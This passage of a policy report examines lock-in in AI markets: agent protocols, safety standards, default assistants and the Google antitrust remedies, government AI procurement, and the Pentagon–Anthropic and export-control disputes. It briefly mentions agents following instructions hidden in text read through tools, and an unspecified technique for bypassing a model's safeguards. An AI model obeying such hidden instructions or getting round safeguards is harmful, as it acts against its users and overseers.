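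The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the best-known attempt to provide that interface. A tool's owner runs a small program that lists what the tool can do, and any application that uses MCP can read the list and send requests. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. MCP's maintainers kept control of technical decisions.

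Google published a different protocol, Agent2Agent, in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Agent2Agent lets agents from different suppliers pass work to one another, so it complements MCP more than it competes with it.

The competition is more direct in payments. In September 2025 Google published a protocol for recording what a buyer has authorised an agent to spend. In the same month OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published one for purchases inside ChatGPT. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had already introduced another, called x402, for paying websites automatically. These companies initially controlled the protocols they introduced. A shop can support several, but it will probably start with the one that brings the most customers, which gives companies with popular agents an advantage.

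Moving a protocol to a foundation prevents its inventor from withdrawing it or changing it alone. The companies that build the leading agents still have more say than others, because they pay for much of the foundation's work and employ many of the people who understand the protocol.

### Is it too early to standardise?

An open protocol makes it easier to change supplier. A business that has connected its AI system to 100 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can replace the model without rebuilding the connections. If each AI company had kept its own interface, those connections would have tied the business to its supplier, as CUDA ties developers to Nvidia's chips.

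But a protocol can spread before anyone knows how to design it well. MCP's first version had no standard way for a remote tool to check who was contacting it, and the developers added one in March 2025. It is harder to stop an agent from following instructions hidden in text it reads through a tool. If safer agents need a quite different kind of connection, thousands of tools will have to change.

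Designers can reduce this risk by letting old and new versions work side by side. MCP's versions are dated, and an application and a tool agree on one when they connect. Similarly, road departments replace outdated signs as they wear out. Standardising as little as possible also helps. Stephenson's gauge fixed the distance between the rails, but railways could still replace steam engines with diesel ones. On balance, the case for early interface standards in AI is good, provided they stay narrow and have a way to change.

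### When AI companies write the safety standards

Safety and audit standards specify how a company must test its models or manage its risks, which makes them design standards, like the road manuals. Unlike compatibility standards, they don't help a customer replace one supplier with another.

Several bodies already write standards for AI. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI systems in 2023. A joint committee of two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is drafting standards to accompany the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow the final versions will be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act those standards cover. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

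Voluntary standards can gain legal force through liability, as the road manuals did. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to some companies that discover a violation through their own review, if they substantially follow NIST's framework or another recognised one. This defence, which resembles Georgia's protection for road designers, gives companies a reason to manage risks, but also a reason to keep following the framework even if they learn of a better approach.

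NIST is a government agency and consulted widely. The risk is greater when companies do most of the drafting, as could happen with the internal controls that six of them have agreed to adopt under the White House Accord. The companies know more than anyone else about how their models behave, so a committee without them would probably write a worse standard. But they could also choose tests that suit their own products or that small rivals can't afford, even without intending to. The engineers who wrote the traffic manual measured the flow of vehicles because they cared about it, and pedestrians were worse off as a result.

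As with AI in hospitals, it would be better for standards to specify results, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request. In some areas nobody yet knows how to measure the result, so a standard has to describe a procedure instead. In those areas, governments have more reason to put outside researchers and affected groups on the committee, and to grant a legal defence only for a few years at a time.

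### The four questions for standards

| | Road manuals | CUDA | Cloud services | Agent protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Since 1935, and streets outlast each edition | Since 2007, through many generations of chips | Contracts last a few years, and the software often longer | MCP dates only from 2024 |
| What do others build around it? | Streets, fire codes and legal defences | Kernels, libraries and programmers' skills | Customers' databases and applications | Connectors to other software |
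| Who must agree to undo it? | The federal government and the states, with courts affecting how far engineers go | Each user | Each customer, subject to its contract | Most makers of agents and tools |
| How fast does the cost of leaving grow? | With each street built | With each tuned kernel, though AI may reduce it | With each service that works on only one cloud | With each connector, but more slowly if versions can coexist |

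A large developer can leave CUDA or a cloud provider without waiting for anyone else, and rival suppliers have good reason to help it, but no developer could leave a legally recognised audit standard this way. The closest equivalent to such a standard in the table is the road manual, in which the 85th-percentile method remained for decades despite weak evidence for it.

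## Defaults and pre-installed choices

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. It is less binding than a road manual because people can usually choose something else, yet many keep the default for years. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* and found a large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. In a choice between two options, this means people pick the preselected one about 27 percent more often, according to Columbia Business School's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*. The effect varied widely between studies, so its size in one setting is a poor guide to its size in another.

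### Why people keep a default

People keep defaults for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | What the person might say | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | "I never thought about it" | Ask them to choose |
| Effort | "I keep meaning to change it" | Make switching quick |
| Implied advice | "I assumed they had picked the best one" | Disclose who paid for the placement |
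| Satisfaction | "I like it" | None, unless they have never tried anything else |

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* adds that people value an option more once they feel it is theirs. A government that misjudges why people keep a default can waste its effort, for instance by offering a one-click switch to people who never think about switching.

### Cash instead of a parking space

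Free parking at work is a default that financially favours driving. If an employer offers a free space and nothing else, staff who take the bus get no benefit. California requires many employers who subsidise parking to offer the cash instead. Staff can still take the space, but they give up the cash if they do.

In *Evaluating the effects of cashing out employer-paid parking*, Donald Shoup, the critic of parking minimums, studied eight firms that complied, which had 1,694 employees in total. The number of people driving to work alone fell by 17 percent, while carpooling rose by 64 percent, public transport use by 50 percent, and walking and cycling by 39 percent. The total distance driven to work fell by 12 percent. Employers told Shoup that the scheme was simple and fair and helped them to recruit.

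The Federal Highway Administration's *An Assessment of the Expected Impacts of City-Level Parking Cash-Out* reports a 13 percent fall in solo driving. The two figures agree if the share of staff driving alone fell from about 76 percent to 63 percent, a drop of 13 percentage points, or 17 percent.

About five in six solo drivers kept driving alone, because they preferred to drive or had no good alternative. Those who changed were responding to money as well as to a new choice, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the default. The law covers only about 3 percent of California's employees, partly because it excludes small firms and employer-owned parking.

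### Paying people to try Bing

Researchers have measured the effect of defaults more carefully in web search than in any other digital service. Google has about 90 percent of the world market and says this is because its search engine is better. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested that claim in a 2024 experiment with American desktop users. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 completed the study. At the start, 96 percent used Google for most of their searches. The table shows what happened to Google users in the three main groups.

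| What the researchers did | What the Google users did |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default and showed them how to set it | 1.2 percent switched to Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those kept Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81 percent accepted, and Bing still had 46 percent of the searches of those who switched two months later |

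Nearly all Google users stayed with Google when they had to choose and switching was easy, which seems to support Google. But a third of the people who had used Bing for two weeks chose to keep it, and 66 percent of those who kept it and answered a later survey said it was better than they had expected. Many Google users were therefore satisfied partly because they had never tried Bing.

Inattention mattered too. Among people still using Bing after the two-day offer, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38 percent said they preferred it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never pay attention to the choice, and that the effort of switching hardly matters on a desktop.

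They then used these results to simulate several policies. A choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points, but would cost users the equivalent of $73 each a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. The most promising policy would start browsers with Bing and ask people to choose later, which would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

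The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall and had signed up to take paid surveys, so they may have been unusually willing to change search engine for $10. Changing a default may also be harder on a phone. The simulated policy effects are less certain than the experimental results, but the difference between asking people and letting them try Bing is too large to dismiss.

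### What Google paid for, and what the court did about it

In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying to be the default search engine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) sets out the court's main findings. By 2021 Google was paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all its other search costs combined. About half of American searches went through the defaults these contracts covered. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked to be free to offer other search engines as the default while keeping its share of the revenue, and Google refused.

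Allcott and colleagues' explanation for why Google would spend $26.3 billion on defaults, even if only 1.2 percent of users would switch when asked, is that the default stops people from ever trying a rival. The court found that the payments, including $20 billion to Apple in 2022, also benefited Google by discouraging Apple from building its own search engine.

The court announced its remedies in September 2025, and they took their final form that December in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025):

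- Google may still pay to be the default, but each contract must end within a year.
- Google may not make a phone maker carry one of its products in order to license another, such as the Google Play app store.
- Google may not pay partners to keep rival products off their devices.
- Google must share some search data with qualified competitors. It must also supply them with search results for five years, covering up to 40 percent of their American queries in the first year and less after that.

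The judge, Amit Mehta, refused to make Google sell Chrome, to require choice screens or to ban payments for defaults. The experiment suggests that choice screens would have made little difference. It is harder to judge whether he was right to allow the payments. He accepted that phone and browser makers would have reason to stay with Google because it could pay the most, but feared that a ban would harm the companies that rely on the money.

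The court and Allcott and colleagues differ on how much user data helps a search engine. The court found that Google had trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, an amount Microsoft would need more than 17 years to collect. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if Bing had Google's data, the share of its searches on which people click a result would rise only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this estimate speculative. Bing also already has a lot of data, so a smaller search engine could gain more.

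### How the ruling covers AI assistants

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) extended the remedies to AI because the court feared that Google would use its position in search to win the market for assistants too. The rules cover AI products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, such as Google's Gemini assistant, but not the AI features in Gmail or Google Photos. The limits on Google's deals with Apple apply to Siri as well as Safari. AI developers that plan to compete in search can also ask for Google's search data, and the court named OpenAI as an obvious candidate.

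All of this could change on appeal. Google gave notice of its appeal in January 2026, saying that people use Google "because they want to" (Mulholland, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, 2026). It wants the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling, or at least to exclude AI companies from the data sharing. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February, seeking the payment ban that Mehta refused (Bloomberg, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). The states argue that without the ban, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Both sides have jointly asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

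### Assistants on phones, at work and at school

Google had started paying for AI placement before the court ruled on remedies. One of its executives testified in April 2025 that the company had been paying Samsung since January to pre-install Gemini, under a contract of at least two years. The judgment now limits such contracts to one year, but only for Google, so other AI companies can still sign longer ones.

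In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next AI models, including those behind Siri, on Gemini. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year. The one-year limit targets deals in which Google pays for placement, so it may not cover this one, in which Apple is the customer. Siri is the iPhone user's default, and Apple chooses the model behind it. Apple could replace Gemini without any user changing a setting, and it has the staff to compare suppliers. This makes Gemini easier to replace, but it also gives users less say over which model they use.

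Microsoft added its Copilot assistant by default to household subscriptions for its office software and raised the price. In Australia, a single-user plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year. The country's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had failed to tell some 2.7 million customers that they could keep the old plan at the old price, and that customers saw this option only if they started to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. If the allegation is right, customers who kept Copilot may not have wanted it, so counting them as users could overstate demand.

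People often can't change the default AI assistant at work or school. A school that runs its email and documents on Google's or Microsoft's software can turn on that company's assistant for every pupil. A pupil who prefers another assistant may have to use it through a personal account, without access to the class's files.

### Have defaults decided which assistant people use?

Defaults have not so far decided which AI assistant leads. ChatGPT launched as a website in November 2022, when OpenAI had no phone, browser or operating system on which to pre-install it. In early 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, while Google reported more than 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app. ChatGPT's lead was probably larger than these figures suggest, because OpenAI's weekly count leaves out people who use it less often. Microsoft can put Copilot in front of every Windows user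 but has not gained a comparable following.

Google relies on this record in its appeal, arguing that AI companies don't need its data because they are doing "as wildly" well as any earlier technology, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Mehta's findings partly support this. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* quotes his conclusion that the market for AI products is "highly competitive" and that Gemini has no distinct advantage in accuracy. On this view, no default can hold users for long, because the ranking of models changes often and people readily switch to a better assistant.

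That account fits the first few years well but may not fit the next few. People who sought out ChatGPT were interested enough to look for it, while those who haven't yet chosen an assistant may care less and use whatever is on their phone. Gemini's reported users nearly doubled between May 2025 and the end of the year, but Google was both improving its models and paying for placement during that time, so it is unclear from the totals which brought people in.

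People may also not notice that another assistant is better. In part of the search experiment, Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Participants rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only about 3 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. If people are as tolerant of slightly worse answers to everyday questions, few will switch to a better assistant. A programmer whose assistant keeps writing code that fails has much more reason to try another.

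A fair test would give some people a new phone with an assistant already installed and others the same phone without one, then compare which assistants the two groups use six months later. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports only the conclusion that a default couldn't stop a much better product from reaching hundreds of millions of people, but may well determine which product people use when the options seem about equally good.

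### Stored memory and the right to take it along

Users can switch search engines easily, but switching assistants may be harder because many assistants now store facts about the user and draw on past conversations. Someone who has spent a year discussing an illness or a business with one assistant would have to explain it all again to another. Switching therefore becomes harder the more a person uses and relies on an assistant.

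Lock-in from an assistant's memory is also fairly easy to reduce, because much of the stored information is ordinary text. A user can ask the old assistant to list what it has stored and paste the answer into the new one. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic and Google both offered tools for importing memory this way. Newcomers have a strong incentive to build such tools, while the company losing the customer has much less incentive to make its export complete. Some things don't transfer as text, such as calendar permissions and projects shared with colleagues. Cloud customers have the same difficulty when they export a database but not the software built around it.

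European data protection law gives people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company, and to have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. Under regulators' guidance, this right doesn't extend to what a company has inferred about someone. It covers a user's own messages, but may not cover a profile that an AI assistant has compiled from them. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires continuous access to data, but only from services the European Commission has designated. The American judgment against Google gives search data to competitors, but doesn't give users a right to move their conversations.

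### The four questions for defaults

| | Search engines | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Google has paid to be Safari's only default since 2005, though each deal must now end within a year | Google's paid placements have the same limit, but other companies' don't |
| What do others build around it? | Advertising budgets, and rankings that improve with user data | Stored memory, links to other software, and routines at work and school |
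| Who must agree to undo it? | Each user, while device and browser makers decide for those who do nothing | Each user on a personal account, but the employer or school on theirs |
| How fast does the cost of leaving grow? | Hardly at all for users | With each month of stored history, unless the user can export it |

For someone with a personal account, the choice of assistant is still among the easiest AI commitments to reverse. Switching is harder for a school once teachers have planned lessons around one assistant and pupils' work is stored in that company's accounts, because the school must retrain staff and move everyone's files at once.

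## Government purchasing

Changing AI assistants can be even harder for a government agency than for a school. An agency may have tens of thousands of people to retrain, and it must keep its records for years and check each new supplier's security. It therefore has good reasons to renew whatever it already uses, so suppliers have an incentive to charge very little at the start.

### From a $1 licence to an exit cost

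A purchase usually becomes a dependence in stages:

1. The supplier charges almost nothing, so the agency signs without working out what it will pay later.
2. Employees learn the product and save their prompts and projects in it.
3. Managers redesign procedures around it, and records build up in its formats.
4. Few rivals have the security approvals to replace it. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).
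5. The contract comes up for renewal, and a rival has to be better or cheaper by more than the cost of moving.

Here is an illustrative example, with invented figures, of an agency with 1,000 employees that paid $1 for its first year.

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Licences from the second year, at $180 per employee | $180,000 a year |
| A rival's licences, at $120 per employee | $120,000 a year |
| Retraining, at four hours each and $50 an hour | $200,000 once |
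| Rebuilding 20 procedures, at $10,000 each | $200,000 once |
| Moving and checking records | $50,000 once |
| Security approval for the rival | $50,000 once |

The agency's annual bill rises by almost $180,000, but leaving costs $500,000. The rival would save the agency only $60,000 a year, so it would take more than eight years to recover the cost of moving. If the next contract lasts two years, the supplier could charge up to $370 per employee a year before the agency would save money by leaving. That is the rival's $120 plus $250 a year for the move, which costs $500 per employee spread over two years.

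The agency may still have made a good purchase. If the product saves each employee an hour a month, it is worth $600 a year per employee, well above even the $370. The agency's mistake was to leave the second year's price open until it had lost most of its bargaining power.

### What happened to the nearly free licences

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole US government. In August 2025 GSA announced that each federal agency could have OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1. It also offered Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of government for $1 and negotiated a price of 47 cents per agency for Google's Gemini. By May 2026 these and similar deals under GSA's OneGov programme had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*.

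Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, warned that the real costs would come later. She said in a webinar that people stay with a product because switching is "such a pain", and that she would cry if she had to delete her own Claude account and the projects in it. Google's terms required agencies to renew at a price per user when the offer ended, while Anthropic's gave no renewal price. Tillipman argued that agencies should secure their terms before the discounts ended because they would lose their bargaining power at renewal.

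The first renewal was gentler than that. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out a deal that runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI waives its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and charges agencies half price for usage. GSA says agencies don't have to commit to a minimum spend, so they can leave without a penalty.

On the other hand, an agency that paid $1 for its first year now pays more as it relies more on ChatGPT. OpenAI has also extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which brings the number of eligible public employees to about 23 million, of whom just over one million already had access. With so many potential customers left to win, OpenAI has a reason to keep prices low for everyone, but that reason will weaken as they sign up. Prices after the discount ends will therefore be a better test of lock-in than current prices.

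FedScoop reported that when GSA announced the OpenAI deal on 10 September, it had not announced renewals for Gemini or Claude, whose offers were due to expire at the end of the month. The evidence on renewal prices therefore comes from only one supplier.

GSA puts the savings from its AI deals at about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it counts, presumably compared with the companies' usual prices. Agencies are unlikely to have bought that many licences at full price, so the government has probably saved much less.

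### The budget office's rules on lock-in

Federal agencies already have instructions to avoid this kind of dependence. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office usually known as M-25-22, requires AI contracts to include protections against lock-in where applicable. The protections it suggests include:

- help from the supplier in transferring knowledge to a successor
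- data and models that the agency can move elsewhere
- rights to the code and models that the supplier produces under the contract
- clear prices and licence terms

OMB also suggests that agencies favour suppliers that neither require minimum spending nor offer discounts for exclusivity. When an agency decides not to renew a contract, it should immediately agree with the supplier on how to hand over the data and in what format.

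These rules came slightly too late for the $1 deals. GSA made its first agreements in August 2025, but the rules cover contracts from bids invited on or after 30 September, 180 days after the memo. They also apply when an agency uses an option to extend an older contract after that date.

The rules also leave out some of the products that are hardest to replace. They exempt national security systems, the intelligence agencies, and ordinary commercial software that includes some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency can therefore get an AI assistant through an office software contract without the new protections, although OMB says the rules would probably cover software used mainly for its AI.

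Agencies also need staff who can write the right contract terms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Officials at the federal disaster agency could not share an AI system's damage assessments with state governments because the agency had not obtained the right to do so when it signed the contract. Another team there used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then could not make the supplier test the system after the award. None of the four agencies was systematically recording such lessons, though all four agreed to start. Without those records, later buyers may well repeat the mistakes.

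### JEDI, a contract for a single cloud

The Pentagon's JEDI contract was the most ambitious attempt to move a government onto one supplier's computers. In 2018 the department had hundreds of separate clouds that shared data badly. It invited bids to build a single cloud for everyone from headquarters to troops in the field, under a contract worth up to $10 billion over up to ten years. The exclusive contracts that bound National City Lines' bus companies to their suppliers also lasted ten years.

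JEDI's planners meant to achieve interoperability by moving everyone onto the same system. The alternative, making different suppliers' systems work together, is harder at first but leaves the buyer free to replace a supplier.

Oracle unsuccessfully challenged the decision to have only one winner. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, and Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump had interfered. A judge halted the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, saying its needs had changed. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for each order under a replacement worth up to $9 billion.

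The failure of JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, is better evidence about delay than about lock-in, because hardly anyone had moved onto it and the Pentagon was never locked in. A ten-year contract with one winner gave each loser a strong reason to sue, and the department took more than four years to reach an arrangement it could use.

### The NHS platform that began with a £1 contract

England's National Health Service (NHS) has gone further with a single supplier. In March 2020 Palantir, an American data company, agreed to help build a Covid-19 data store for £1. That December it received a two-year contract worth about £23 million. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a competition to supply the Federated Data Platform, for up to £330 million over seven years. The platform combines information that hospitals already hold, such as waiting lists and operating theatre schedules,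 so that staff can plan operations and discharges.

The NHS kept some ways to leave Palantir. Hospitals control their patients' data, and Palantir may process it only on their instructions. The contract has a break point in 2027, and large British public contracts normally require the supplier to maintain an exit plan and help with the handover.

These terms protect the data better than the applications built on it. Because the platform runs on Foundry, Palantir's own software, a successor could take over the records but would probably have to rebuild many of the applications, and hospital staff would have to learn the new versions. NHS England also blanked out most of the contract's pages when it first published them, which made it hard for outsiders to judge what leaving would cost.

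It is unclear from this sequence whether the £1 contract led to Palantir's later ones. Other companies could bid in 2023, and the NHS may have chosen the best product. But by then Palantir had worked with NHS data for more than three years, and its rivals had to compete against that experience. Competing will be harder at the break point, because each hospital that joins the platform adds staff to retrain and applications to replace.

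### When the Pentagon turned on a supplier

A government can also cut off a supplier, using powers that no ordinary customer has. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

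According to the court order, on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

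The phase-out is a sign of how much the military already relied on Claude, because the Pentagon could ban the product faster than it could replace it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk.

The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of two risk designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that once Anthropic's models were running in national security systems, the company could not access them and had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

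A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. It rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision. Earlier in the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same court had weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

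Lin's findings make a deliberate shutdown by Anthropic look unlikely in the systems it had already delivered. But the general worry is reasonable, whatever a contract permits. Tillipman (2026) points out in a separate article that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows any lawful use, while OpenAI keeps control of the cloud on which its models run. That control may limit the Pentagon more in practice than the written restrictions Anthropic wanted.

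Hegseth could risk threatening Anthropic because, as he told its representatives, the department had many other vendors. In July 2025 it had signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each capped at $200 million. Having several suppliers made the Pentagon less dependent on any of them and also made it easier to punish one.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The next order affected far more than the government's own contracts. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling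 both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had consistently held that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

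On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Customers could use Anthropic's older models or a rival's in the meantime, so the interruption was probably tolerable for most. But a foreign hospital or ministry that had built a procedure around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight because of a dispute it had no part in.

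### What "sovereign AI" buys

Many governments want to avoid that position, and American companies now sell them products to help them do so. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey, examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI market as AI sovereignty. It concluded that the products give countries more control over their data and computers but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies.

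Nvidia, for example, has led or supported the building of "AI factories" in 25 countries. These are ready-made data centres full of its chips, often run by a national telephone company. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue. The data stays in the country, but the next generation of chips still has to come from Nvidia, with the US government's permission. US export controls seriously delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

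The table shows which risks three arrangements reduce.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud, with the customer holding the encryption keys | The provider reading the data | The provider may have to suspend the service |
| A national data centre with Nvidia chips | Dependence on a foreign cloud company | The country may not get new chips |
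| An openly published model on the government's own computers | Another country switching off the model | The model may fall behind, and the chips still wear out |

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that American law still applies to those services. They advise governments to seek more choice, for instance through open-source AI, without giving up access to the strongest systems. That seems right for most countries, since very few could build every layer themselves. A government should first decide whether it fears spying, a shutdown or high prices most, because a product that protects against one may not protect against the others.

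### The case for one large supplier

Some officials would accept more dependence in return for speed. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. With one big contract, every office could order in days. The government would also have fewer systems to check for security and could, in principle, get a volume discount. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing service, argues that agencies weaken the government's bargaining position and end up with different terms when they buy separately.

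Her argument supports having one buyer, not one supplier. GSA negotiated for the whole government and still made deals with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An agency could order from any of them quickly, as Pentagon offices now can from four cloud companies. The government therefore seems able to get most of the gain in speed and price without relying on a single supplier.

The security case for using a single supplier is stronger. Each additional supplier needs vetting and gives attackers another way in. But a government with one supplier has no alternative if that supplier fails or if another department orders the supplier to withdraw a model, as happened in June.

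Using several suppliers also creates problems. A GAO review of cloud purchasing found that large agencies with more than one provider had trouble making the systems work together, and incompatible cloud services make that worse. An agency can easily buy chatbots for drafting letters from several companies, but a platform that has to combine the records of many hospitals is harder to divide among suppliers. The NHS therefore had a better reason to choose one supplier than an agency buying office assistants would have, but it also needed stronger exit terms.

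A senior GSA official told GAO that search engines such as AltaVista and Ask Jeeves looked like safe choices in the early 2000s. The official advised against committing to their AI equivalents before the eventual leaders emerge.

### The four questions for public contracts

| | Office AI licences | NHS data platform | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | OpenAI's current offer ends in December 2028 | Up to seven years from 2023, with a break point in 2027 | Two years for Anthropic's 2025 agreement |
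| What do others build around it? | Saved projects, procedures and staff training | Hospital applications and the routines that use them | Classified systems, and contractors' products with the model inside |
| Who must agree to undo it? | Each agency | NHS England, with the cooperation of hospitals | The Pentagon, though courts can overrule it |
| How fast does the cost of leaving grow? | With each procedure built on the product | With each hospital that joins | With each new use, though it falls as more suppliers gain security approval |

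Unlike most streets and zoning codes, public contracts have an end date, but an agency can switch vendors then only if it prepares early. If a new contract takes two years to award, an agency that wants to replace ChatGPT when the discount ends in December 2028 has to start by December 2026, unless it can order a replacement through an existing contract.

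## Whether fast AI progress weakens or strengthens lock-in

The speed of AI progress is the best reason to doubt that car dependence is a useful guide to AI. A motorway that opened in 1956 was much the same thirty years later, so people had time to build their lives around it. AI companies replace their models within months. Every model that an agency could compare today will probably be out of date by the time OpenAI's government discount ends in December 2028. That pace may leave too little time for anyone to become locked in. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue the opposite, that advanced AI could make a set of rules last longer than any in history.

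### Leads that last for weeks

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks AI models on a combined index. On 28 October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, though only selected users could try it. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, Neon scored about as well as Fable 5.2 at half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

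Revenue has shifted quickly too. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In December, Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue had held at an annualized rate of about $50 billion for two months that autumn, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

These figures are weaker evidence of switching than they seem, because so many businesses are buying AI for the first time that a newcomer can grow this fast without taking customers from anyone. A better test is whether companies will leave a supplier they have relied on for years, but few have used any AI supplier for that long.

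Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. Customers who can accept that delay have an alternative to every leading company, which limits what any of them can charge.

### Agents that do the moving

AI is also making it easier to leave AI suppliers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A business that can write software that quickly can also rewrite it for a new supplier, much as agents can convert programs written for Nvidia's chips to run on AMD's.

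Other costs of moving will fall more slowly. The invented agency in the section on purchasing would have to spend $500,000 to change its office assistant, half of it on rebuilding procedures and moving records. If AI agents did that work for a tenth of the price, the move would cost $275,000, and the agency would recover the money in under five years instead of more than eight. It would still have to retrain its staff and get security approval for the new supplier.

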